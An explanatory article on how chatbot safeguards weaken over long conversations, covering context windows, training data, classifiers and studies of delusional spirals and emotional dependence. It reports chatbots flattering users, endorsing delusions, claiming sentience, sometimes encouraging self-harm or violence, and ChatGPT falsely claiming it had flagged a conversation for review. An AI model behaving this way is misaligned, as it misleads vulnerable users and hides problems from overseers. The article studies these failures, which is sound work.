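# Chatbot failures in long conversations that users revealed first

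## How a long conversation differs from a test prompt

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer written messages in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. In 2025, users, families and journalists publicized three ways that conversations with chatbots go wrong. Some chatbots reinforced delusions by affirming or elaborating false beliefs that a user held with fixed conviction, or by helping the user act on them. Some fostered emotional dependence, an attachment to the chatbot that interfered with the person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The safeguards that makers had trained into their models could also become less reliable as a conversation grew longer, as OpenAI acknowledged that August in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025).

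Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) report in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* that delusions linked to chatbots often develop over hundreds or thousands of exchanges, while most research on how safely models respond has used brief conversations. The difference matters because of how chatbots produce replies.

### What the model receives at each turn

The model behind a chatbot keeps no running record of a conversation between one reply and the next. Documentation for developers from OpenAI describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless". For a second reply to fit the first, the software has to send the first exchange back along with the new message. If someone asks for a joke and then asks why it is funny, the second request contains the original request, the joke and the new question. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes the same cycle for Claude: the input at each turn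 is all the earlier conversation plus the new message, and the reply then joins the input for the next turn. (A turn here means one user message together with the chatbot's reply.)

The model's context is everything it can draw on when it writes a reply. Besides the conversation, it usually includes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the maker puts before the user's first message.

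By the fiftieth turn, the input can contain forty-nine of the model's own earlier replies. The model receives them as ordinary text, so if researchers insert a conversation that a different model wrote, the model under test has, as Nicholls and colleagues put it, "no formal basis to distinguish" it from its own words. If the twelfth reply called a user's theory of physics a breakthrough, that judgment is part of the input for every later reply until it drops out of the context.

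Earlier text has such influence because of in-context learning, the tendency of a language model to adapt to patterns in its context without further training. If a model is given a list of English words with their French translations, and the last word has no translation, it will most likely supply the French, though nobody asked for it. In a conversation, the patterns include the user's vocabulary and tone, the assumptions both sides have been working from, and how the model has replied to earlier messages. Drawing on previous experiments, Nicholls and colleagues report that models give such material more weight as it accumulates, and that it can sometimes override patterns from the original training.

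Users usually want a model to adapt to the conversation. A programmer who has explained a project's conventions once does not want to explain them again. But the model adapts in the same way when a user has spent an evening describing secret messages in car number plates and its earlier replies have treated the messages as real. In-context learning explains why the history matters so much, but not whether it will make a given model's responses safer or less safe. Some of the five models that Nicholls and colleagues tested responded more safely when the context held more of a delusional conversation.

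### Larger windows and memory across chats

A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once, measured in tokens, which are often a little shorter than a word. The original ChatGPT had a window of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, so after a handful of exchanges it could no longer read the earliest text. Windows have since grown roughly 250-fold. OpenAI's model guide *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens, and Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives a million for the company's current models in ordinary chat.

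In June 2026 OpenAI's *Pricing* listed a total context window of 27,000 tokens for the standard model on the free plan, with room for about twelve pages of user input. When the window fills, some chat software drops the oldest messages first. Anthropic's software summarises earlier messages on paid plans with the necessary feature switched on, which lets most conversations continue indefinitely. Either method could lose a passing remark from the start of a conversation, including one that should make later replies more cautious. The model may also give too little weight to text that still fits, because accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, an effect Anthropic calls "context rot".

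Chats used to be separate, but in February 2024 OpenAI began testing memory, a feature that carries information from earlier conversations into new ones. Metz's *ChatGPT is going to start remembering personal details about you now* (2024) gives a user's avocado allergy as one example. The feature has since expanded, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail among its possible sources. The software selects what seems relevant to a reply and does not retain every detail.

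Memories from earlier chats take up room in the same context window as the current conversation, so the first message of a new chat may come with months of history attached. A test that starts from an empty context leaves that history out. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that memory had in some cases worsened the effects of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or please the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. OpenAI had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

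Nicholls and colleagues consider this growth in context windows and memory part of the phenomenon, because the delusions could not have taken the form they did without sustained, continuous dialogue. They seem right about the form, but this does not show that longer windows caused the delusions, since people held delusional beliefs long before chatbots existed.

### Safety training and its short examples

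After pretraining, a language model will continue almost any kind of text, including harmful text. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant. OpenAI first trains the model on a broad set of ideal replies written by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them with a set of reward signals and updates the model to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users.

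Safety training is the part of this process that concerns harmful replies. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models not to give instructions for self-harm, but to respond with sympathy and steer the person toward help. This training makes some replies more likely and others less likely. The model does not look up a rule before it answers, so developers have to measure how well the training works in situations unlike the training examples.

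Many of those training examples have been short. Commercial developers rarely publish what their training data contains, so the evidence comes mainly from open models. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) found in *TurnWise* that open recipes for training language models consist primarily of single-turn data, meaning one prompt and one reply. In Tulu, a widely used open training set, 95.5% of roughly 912,000 examples are single-turn, according to *Fixing It in Post* (2025). SmolTalk, another open set, is an exception at 70% multi-turn, but its most common multi-turn format has six messages, or three turns as defined here, which is far shorter than a conversation that runs for weeks.

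Part of the reason is that collecting real conversations by hand is expensive and, as Graf and colleagues note, simulating users is difficult. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) points out that single-turn examples are also easy to generate and to score in isolation. The paper reports that manual inspection of a multi-turn dataset found later replies that had drifted from the user's original intent and conversations that trailed off into chitchat. Adding unscreened long dialogues to the training data can therefore teach a model to do the same.

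The way companies collect human judgments also favours single replies over whole conversations. Raters usually compare two possible replies to the final message of a conversation and leave the earlier replies unrated, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). One precaution against sycophancy is to have one person write the prompt and another judge the replies. This makes multi-turn data impractical to gather, because a live conversation cannot easily wait for a second person's verdict at every turn. The precaution therefore favours short examples, which reveal the least about how flattery builds up.

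Training on short examples may leave models worse at handling conversations. Graf and colleagues compared a model's reply at the end of a conversation of up to eight user messages with the same model's reply to the same request on its own. A language model judged which reply was better. A score below 50% means the model did worse in conversation, and nine of ten models scored below 50%, including GPT-5 Chat at 40.2%. When the researchers fine-tuned a small open model on 10,000 additional multi-turn conversations, its score rose from 30.1% to 42.9%, but it did somewhat worse on single-turn tests of knowledge and of following instructions.

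Those scores measure the general quality of replies. On safety, *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) reports that small open models with single-turn safety training lost more than 40% of their safety in multi-turn tests, and that multi-turn training improved results in both kinds of test. The models had three and seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading commercial systems are thought to have, so the drop may be larger or smaller in those systems.

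### Classifiers

Besides training their models, chatbot makers use classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models that scan conversations for particular kinds of content. Anthropic explained in December 2025 that one classifier on Claude's website checks for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including in fiction, and triggers a banner with links to helplines. OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that go against its models' safety training, with stronger protections for minors.

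A classifier is separate from the model that writes the replies, so it does not automatically pick up that model's flattering or conspiratorial tone. But OpenAI says content that should have been blocked sometimes got through, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity. Warning signs may also be in a different chat. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. The company keeps them for a limited time, separately from memory, for use in rare cases of serious risk.

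### Tests before release

Before a new model reaches the public, its maker tries it out in several ways. The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of test | What the testers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn test | Send one prompt with no earlier conversation and grade the one reply | Ask "Is it safe to skip a night's sleep?" and grade the answer |
| Multi-turn test | Grade replies that come after earlier exchanges | Discuss insomnia for ten turns, then ask the same question |
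| Offline evaluation | Run a prepared set of prompts through the model, away from live users | Score a new model on 1,000 stored health questions |
| Red teaming | Try deliberately to draw out harmful replies | Pose as a novelist to obtain a working recipe for a poison |
| A/B test | Give a small group of users the new version and compare it with the old one | Compare thumbs-up rates for the two versions over a week |

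The categories overlap, since an offline evaluation or a red-teaming session can be single-turn or multi-turn. Only the A/B test involves members of the public having conversations of whatever length they choose. It usually measures ratings and usage, which show whether people liked the replies. OpenAI also had its own experts chat informally with each new model. Its safety evaluations focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, but also covered answers to questions about suicide and health. OpenAI had these checks in place when it released a noticeably sycophantic update in April 2025.

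Single-turn tests are easy to run and repeat. For a multi-turn test, somebody has to supply the user's side of the conversation from a script, a simulated user or a real past conversation. This is worth the extra work because the right reply can depend on earlier messages that a single-turn test leaves out.

A user might ask a chatbot, "Can you help me write a resignation letter?" In one conversation, the user has just described a signed contract with a new employer and asked how much notice to give. A good reply is a polite letter with the correct date. In another, the user has spent the evening planning to sell hand-painted umbrellas, has mentioned savings that cover one month's rent, and hasn't sold an umbrella yet. The chatbot has called the plan brilliant. A good reply here would bring up the rent, and probably take back some of the praise, before helping with the letter. A grader who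 saw only the message would give the polite letter full marks. In the second conversation, the model's context also contains its earlier praise, and in-context learning makes further praise more likely.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately to 97.2% of single messages about suicide and self-harm that involved clear risk, and its successor, Opus 4.5, to 98.6%. In multi-turn conversations on the same subject, Opus 4.1 scored 56% and Opus 4.5 scored 86%. The multi-turn test also covered other skills, such as asking clarifying questions, so the drop in scores does not measure the effect of length alone. The gap between the two models is more informative, because it grew from 1.4 points on single messages to 30 points in conversation.

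## Reinforcement of delusions

The DSM, American psychiatry's diagnostic handbook, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". A chatbot reinforces a delusion when it affirms the belief, builds on it or helps the person act on it. In a delusional spiral, the user and chatbot draw each other further from reality over a long conversation.

A chatbot's help can look innocent when the request is alarming only because of earlier messages. An article from McGill University describes a test in which researchers gave Google's chatbot Gemini hints of a delusion and then asked for the tallest buildings in London with public access. When they wrote that they were going to the tallest one to share their message with the world, Gemini wished them "profound clarity".

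### What counts as reinforcement

A chatbot reinforces a delusion when it strengthens a belief that the person already holds too firmly, or is coming to hold too firmly. It can do this without making any factual error, as the list of buildings shows. By contrast, if a chatbot gives the wrong year for a treaty, the user will probably drop it on seeing the right one.

Sycophancy is a wider category than reinforcement of delusions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects examples from GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2025. In one, the model flattered a user by endorsing a plainly absurd product idea, and the worst likely result was a bad product. When another user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." That reply is also flattery, but it affirms something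 the user apparently believed was real.

Some cases are harder to classify. Suppose a retired engineer believes that the Egyptians built the pyramids as water pumps, and a chatbot calls the theory brilliant. The chatbot is being sycophantic. Under the definition, it is also reinforcing a delusion if no objection could change the engineer's mind, even though the belief hurts nobody. If a good objection could, the engineer just has an eccentric opinion. It seems right to include harmless delusions, because the engineer might later spend the family's savings on a prototype, but a company that counts them will also count many people who need no help.

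Religious beliefs can also resist evidence, so researchers who define delusions by that trait alone risk including them, unless they exempt beliefs that many people share. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, excluded astrology and common religions, whether or not they are true. This exemption depends on a belief's popularity, so it doesn't protect a new religion with few followers, but it usually gives the expected answer. A person's belief that he is Jesus, for example, can still count as a delusion even though Christianity is exempt. Michael Lines, who sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleges that over weeks of exchanges with ChatGPT he came to see himself as Jesus and the chatbot as God, and nearly died by suicide. According to Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026),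 the logs showed that ChatGPT persisted even after Lines wrote that he worried he was being delusional.

Enthusiastic replies to requests for fiction or role-play do not reinforce a delusion if the user does not believe the content. A novelist, for example, may ask for a chapter in which the dead speak through radios without believing that they do. But a user's belief can change while the text stays much the same. One person whose chats Moore and colleagues studied began by generating fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a fictional character. By then, a reply in that character's voice would have reinforced the delusion, even if the same reply would have been only role-play at the start.

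### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

News reports often call these episodes "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis. Psychosis is broader than delusion and can also involve hallucinations, disorganised thought and speech, and difficulty functioning. A chat log is good evidence of what someone believes but much weaker evidence of these other symptoms. Moore and colleagues, whose team includes a psychiatrist, therefore prefer "AI delusions", which refers to a symptom without implying a diagnosis. "AI psychosis" also suggests that the chatbot caused the illness, which is a separate question and harder to answer.

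Some clinicians do use the term "AI-induced psychosis". The American Psychiatric Association's *Psych News Special Report* devoted an episode to it, with warning signs in mood, behaviour and sleep as well as thought. A doctor who meets a sleepless, agitated patient with strange beliefs has to consider psychosis as a whole, and some of the people in the news already had a psychotic illness. Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with schizoaffective disorder, came to believe that he had contacted a conscious entity inside OpenAI's software and that the company had murdered her. Police shot and killed him in April 2025 after he reportedly charged at them with a knife.

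The alternative terms have problems too. Michigan Public (2026) reports that people use "AI delusions" and "spirals" for unhealthy emotional attachments as well as for breaks with reality. Still, "delusion" has a definition that researchers can try to apply to a transcript, and it describes people with no psychiatric history better than "psychosis" does.

### Allan Brooks and ChatGPT

The best-documented of those people is Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father of three in Toronto. According to Futurism, Brooks had used ChatGPT since its early days for financial advice and recipes. In May 2025 he spent 21 days in a conversation with it. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours. That is an average of about fourteen hours a day.

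The conversation began with thought experiments. Brooks came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula with limitless potential, and ChatGPT encouraged the idea. He then became convinced that the technology that the modern world relies on was in imminent danger and that the world's fate depended on what he did next.

He had doubts and raised them with ChatGPT, at one point asking whether it was just hyping him up. In their psychiatric summary of the case, Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues report that ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times that the discovery was real. Asking for a reality check was sensible, but he asked ChatGPT each time, and its earlier assurances could still have been in its context.

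Brooks gave up his belief with the help of a second chatbot, Google's Gemini, after asking for its opinion. Gemini had taken no part in the previous three weeks, which suggests that the accumulated conversation with ChatGPT contributed to the belief. However, Gemini was also a different model with different training, and a single case cannot separate the two explanations. The word "delusion" also does not quite fit, because a belief that gives way to a second opinion is not fixed in the DSM's sense, although this one lasted as long as ChatGPT was answering the objections.

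Once Brooks understood what had happened, he demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI. It falsely replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review", and later that it had submitted several critical flags. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support staff, describing the psychological harm and enclosing excerpts. He received mostly generic replies, including advice on how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

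Steven Adler, who left OpenAI in late 2024 after four years there, obtained the full transcript from Brooks and published an analysis in October 2025. ChatGPT's claims about reporting itself were so insistent that Adler, despite knowing how the system worked, began to wonder whether OpenAI had added that ability. The company confirmed that it had not.

Adler also ran the transcript through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly. More than 85% of the ChatGPT messages he checked showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was unique, according to Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that the agreement figure comes from a sample of 200 messages.

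Adler concluded that OpenAI had the tools to notice the problem but had not connected them to the rest of its safety system. The percentages only partly support the claim about the tools, because a chatbot that helps with recipes also agrees with its user most of the time. A practical alarm would need a threshold that ordinary conversations rarely reach. Still, existing tools could measure the agreement, and Brooks had reported the problem to OpenAI himself. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, including by encouraging breaks in long sessions.

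Other users recognised their own experience in Brooks's story. A man named James, who was trying to rescue what he took to be a trapped chatbot, read about Brooks in *The New York Times* and realised the same thing had happened to him. CBS News describes another man who spent six months and a lot of money on a chatbot for treating trauma, after ChatGPT told him he had discovered a new way to train AI. He learned of Brooks from a television report. Brooks later helped found a support group, which James now helps moderate.

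### Nineteen users' chat logs

Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 users through a survey and the Human Line Project, a non-profit support group for people who report emotional harm from AI. Some of the users had already appeared in the press. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, and the longest had 5,067. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

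About half the users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half discussed whether the AI was sentient. One user tried to found a church. Another believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, and died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

The researchers defined 28 kinds of message, which they call codes, to describe what happened in the logs. Some codes apply to the user, such as expressing a delusional belief, and some to the chatbot, such as claiming to have feelings. The team drew up 53 candidate codes from samples of the logs and cut them down over several rounds. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score from 0 to 10 how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

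The researchers checked 560 of these judgments by hand, with three people rating each message. The model agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time. Its kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.566, close to the 0.613 among the human raters. In 116 cases the model applied a code that the human majority rejected, and in only 8 it missed one that they accepted. Most of the rates are therefore more likely to be too high than too low, though some codes are much more reliable than others.

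| What the message does | Average share of messages | Matches in the check that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% of chatbot messages | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% of chatbot messages | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of chatbot messages | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages | 13 of 14 |
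| User expresses a delusion | 15.5% of user messages | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% of chatbot messages | 11 of 12 |

The shares are averaged across users, so the person who contributed 31% of all the messages does not dominate them. The figures for praise, sentience and romance look fairly reliable. The figure for grand significance looks too high, although the logs contain striking examples, including a reply that called a user's idea the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

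The share of messages endorsing delusions was about twice as high for chatbots as for users. This difference may partly reflect length, since chatbot replies are often longer than user messages and have more room for a delusional sentence. The counts also do not show who raised an idea first, so they do not establish that the chatbots were leading. The team's summaries of individual logs include examples of both the user and the chatbot leading. One user brought in a large amount of text about AI consciousness, while another came to believe in a way of seeing into the future after the chatbot gave an erroneous explanation of physics.

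The study also links the content of messages to the length of conversations. For each code, the researchers fitted the equation

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (position in the conversation) + error.

The quantity exp(β₁) is the remaining length of a conversation after a message with the code, divided by the remaining length after a message without it at the same relative position. This ratio was above two for romantic interest, whether the user or the chatbot expressed it. Conversations also tended to go on longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

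The paper suggests that such talk could either promote heavy use or result from it. A third possibility is that the people who fell in love with a chatbot also talked to it longest about everything. The equation has no term for differences between users, so this would raise the ratio even if romantic messages did not make anyone talk longer. Comparing conversations by the same user would be more convincing.

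Chatbots responded inconsistently to people in crisis. Two researchers read every message that the model had labelled as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm and 82 in which they expressed violent thoughts. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After violent messages, they discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in a third. The figures for encouragement are uncertain, because people confirmed only 3 of the 10 matches they checked for self-harm and 3 of the 10 for violence. Some examples were clear, though. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company for supposedly killing his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted to "burn them", do it with her beside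 him.

All 19 users, or their family members, had reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the sample cannot be used to estimate how common spirals are. The study also had no comparison group of ordinary users, so it is unclear whether praise in 65% of replies is unusual. The team had no clinical diagnoses and often lacked part of a user's chat history. Brooks's experience was not an isolated case, however, since similar beliefs and replies appeared in the chats of people with quite different interests.

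### How belief and agreement feed each other

Dohnány et al. attribute these episodes to "bidirectional belief amplification", a feedback loop between chatbots' tendencies and the ordinary biases of human thinking. One example is the user from the earlier discussion of context who sees secret messages in number plates.

A user mentions, half joking, that three license plates he saw today ended in 417. The model has learned to produce replies that people like, so it compliments him on his eye for patterns. He then asks what 417 might mean. The question assumes that the number means something, and a model trained to be helpful will suggest a theory that he did not have before the conversation.

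The next day he looks for 417 and finds it, as anyone would after a day of looking. He truthfully reports the sighting, sounding a little more confident than before. The model's context now contains his theory, its own approval of that theory and what looks like new evidence, and in-context learning favours further approval. The model's new reply depends heavily on its first one and on the confidence in his message, but he takes it as a second opinion.

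The chat logs give some support to this account. Moore and colleagues often saw chatbots rephrase and extend what a user had said, then add that it had grand implications. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Only 2.7% of replies dismissed contrary evidence, so chatbots seem to have sustained the spirals mainly by encouraging users rather than arguing with them.

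The researchers told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that a chatbot offers endless attention and reassurance without the pushback that a confidant or therapist would typically provide. Friends can also encourage a bad idea, but they get tired or bored, and most eventually object. As the conversation with the chatbot takes up more of the day, the user sees less of the people who might have objected.

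The loop breaks if the model declines to go along with the user's delusions, as some models do. When researchers in New York and London simulated a delusional user, Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions while Claude and a newer ChatGPT model did not, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*. *AI-Induced Psychosis*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that ChatGPT could explain why it was wrong to drive a user towards psychosis but would still do it in conversation.

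### The arithmetic of agreement

A small calculation shows how quickly repeated agreement can raise a user's confidence. Suppose a user thinks her theory has a 1% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 99. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, she should multiply those odds by the strength of each new piece of evidence. The strength is the probability of seeing the evidence if the theory is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the theory is false.

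She assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true theory as with a false one, so each agreeing reply doubles her odds, which start at 1 to 99. After three replies they are 8 to 99, or about 7%. After five they are 32 to 99, or 24%. After seven they are 128 to 99, or 56%, and she now thinks the theory is more likely true than false. After fifty, roughly the number of reassurances Brooks received, they would be about eleven trillion to one in favour.

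Her multiplication is correct, but it wrongly assumes that the chatbot's agreement depends on whether the theory is true. If the chatbot would agree either way, each reply has a strength of one, and her odds should stay at 1 to 99 however many times it agrees. Even if it agrees with 95% of true theories and 90% of false ones, seven agreeing replies, treated as independent, would raise her belief only from 1% to about 1.5%. The replies are not really independent, because each one draws on the ones before.

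*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake more fully. Its simulated user wants to know which of two claims is true, for instance that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous, and starts at 50% for each. In every round she states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.

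The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic reply makes whichever claim about the evidence best supports the opinion the user has just stated, inventing a headline if necessary. The share of sycophantic replies, π, varies from 0 to 1. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule as though every reply were impartial.

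Each reply therefore multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5 (60% divided by 40%). To become 99% sure of the false claim, she needs twelve more replies for it than against it. The paper calls reaching that level within 100 rounds a catastrophic delusional spiral, and reports 10,000 simulated conversations for each value of π.

With an impartial chatbot, such spirals almost never happened. They became significantly more common once a tenth of replies were sycophantic, and the rate rose with π until, at π = 1, half of all users ended up sure of the false claim. The evidence plays no part at that setting, because the chatbot supports whichever opinion the user voices first. Her next opinion is then likely to be the same, and half of users start on the wrong side. For comparison, the study also simulated a chatbot that made random claims regardless of the user's opinion. It caused spirals too,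 but fewer at every level, so the extra harm came from the feedback between the user's opinions and the replies.

Stopping the chatbot from making things up made spirals less common but did not solve the problem. The researchers tested a version that could report only true evidence but could choose which piece to mention. To a user worried about vaccines, it would pass on a real report of a severe allergic reaction and leave out a real study that found no link with autism. Fact-checking each reply would have found no errors. Spirals were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when a tenth of replies were sycophantic.

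In another version of the simulation, the user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is as the conversation proceeds. This warning made spirals much less common, especially with the most sycophantic chatbots, because constant agreement is easy to notice. When between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, spirals still occurred significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. The risk also remained when the warned user talked to a sycophantic chatbot that said only true things. That chatbot was more dangerous to her than one that invented evidence, probably because selective truth leaves fewer signs of bias. Brooks similarly came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him but continued to spiral for a time.

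Chandra and colleagues argue that real people are unlikely to do better than an ideal reasoner, so nobody should blame delusional spirals on lazy thinking. This is a persuasive defence of the users, but it matters that the model starts them at 50% belief in the false claim. A user who began at 1% and spoke her mind as the model assumes would voice the false claim only once in a hundred messages, and the sycophantic chatbot would support the truth in the other ninety-nine. For a far-fetched belief to grow from 1%, the user has to keep bringing it up for some other reason, perhaps because it is exciting or frightening, or because she wants to know whether it could be true, and Brooks did ask about his formula repeatedly.

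The simulated user also has no source of information except the chatbot. Real users can ask a friend, a mathematician or another chatbot, so in that respect an ordinary person may be safer than the model's ideal reasoner. Outside sources help only if people consult them, and Brooks was deluded for about three weeks before an outside opinion helped him recover.

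## Emotional dependence

Someone can rely on a chatbot too much without believing anything false. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) calls emotional dependence "emotional reliance" and distinguishes healthy engagement from signs of "exclusive attachment to the model" at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

### What counts as dependence

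People can use a chatbot heavily without becoming attached to it. A translator, for example, may use ChatGPT for eight hours a day and never think about it after work. Affection for a product is also common and usually harmless. Some people name their cars and feel sad when they sell them, but the car doesn't keep them from their friends. Emotional support from a chatbot can even help a relationship and lead to more human contact, as when a man rehearses an apology with ChatGPT and then phones his brother to deliver it.

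OpenAI's criterion is harder to apply to a housebound widower whose only regular conversation is with a chatbot. His attachment is exclusive, but it has not displaced any relationships, because he had none. Unless his wellbeing or obligations suffer, he does not meet the criterion, and that seems right. He would meet it if a neighbour began inviting him to play cards and he declined so he could talk to the chatbot. His chat log might look the same in both cases, since he has no particular reason to mention the neighbour.

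The word "exclusive", by contrast, makes the definition too narrow, so exclusivity works better as a warning sign than as a requirement. A woman with a husband and many friends might keep missing deadlines because she stays up until four in the morning with a companion chatbot. She isn't exclusively attached to it, but it would be odd to leave her out.

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research by Liu and colleagues that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who reported less loneliness but more problematic use. Whether their wellbeing has suffered depends on how much weight one gives to each. For other users, dependence may be mainly a symptom of loneliness. One user quoted in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else".

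### Why each reply can look fine

A woman who has just moved to a new city might tell a chatbot about her day every evening. The chatbot replies kindly and asks how her presentation went. In the sixth week, she stops going to her climbing club because chatting is easier than getting to know people who are already friends with each other. She doesn't tell the chatbot. A grader could read every reply from those six weeks and find nothing to mark down, because the harm is that she stopped going to the club.

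In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study of OpenAI's own product, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) wrote that repeated use could cause harm that does not appear in any single chat, and that such harm "may not be discernible from interactions with the model alone".

Some replies should be rated poorly even when read in isolation. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companion chatbots that said they needed the user and presented their love as conditional on the user's investment. One constantly asked a woman for reassurance that she loved it.

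OpenAI trains its models to encourage contact with other people. In its sample conversation, a user says they prefer talking to AIs over real people. The model thanks the user, explains that it is there to add to the good things people give, not replace them, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier.

In October 2025 OpenAI introduced a test for emotional reliance and added it to the standard safety checks for new models. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August version of ChatGPT's default model avoided disallowed replies in 50.7% of the test cases, and the October version in 97.6%. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly, so the first figure doesn't measure how the model performed in ordinary conversations. Clinicians who rated replies on reliance, suicide and mental health agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so there is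 also some doubt about what a good reply is.

Such a test can catch a bad answer to someone who says they prefer AI to people. The climber never says anything like that, so the test would probably miss a bad answer to her.

### The OpenAI and MIT studies

Researchers have to follow people over time or ask them about the rest of their lives to find harms of this sort. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did both in two linked studies released in March 2025.

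In November 2024, Phang and colleagues surveyed ChatGPT users through a pop-up on the ChatGPT website and received 4,076 responses. Of these, 1,743 came from "power users", who had ranked among the thousand heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on at least one day. Power users were slightly more likely than other voice users to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did. People chose whether to answer, so the results may not reflect voice users in general.

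The team also ran automatic classifiers on more than three million conversations, looking for signs such as pet names and requests for support. Among about 6,000 power users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a small number triggered them in more than half of their conversations. These people would not stand out in an average over all users, and a random sample of chats would include few of them.

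Usage data can't separate the effects of a chatbot from the troubles that lead people to it. Fang, Liu and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished, and asked them to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

Participants were randomly assigned to communicate with the chatbot by text, through a neutral voice or through a more expressive "engaging" voice. They were also randomly assigned a type of conversation. Some could discuss anything, some received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and some received an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. This made nine groups of about 109 people.

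Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The dependence scale covers distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. The problematic use scale covers compulsive use that damages other parts of life. OpenAI's criterion draws on both scales, because it requires both attachment and harm.

The table gives regression coefficients, which adjust for each person's earlier score. A plus sign means more of the outcome.

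| Outcome and scale | Neutral voice instead of text | Engaging voice instead of text | Personal instead of open topics | More time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialising (0–5) | none reported | +0.03 (not significant) | none reported | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

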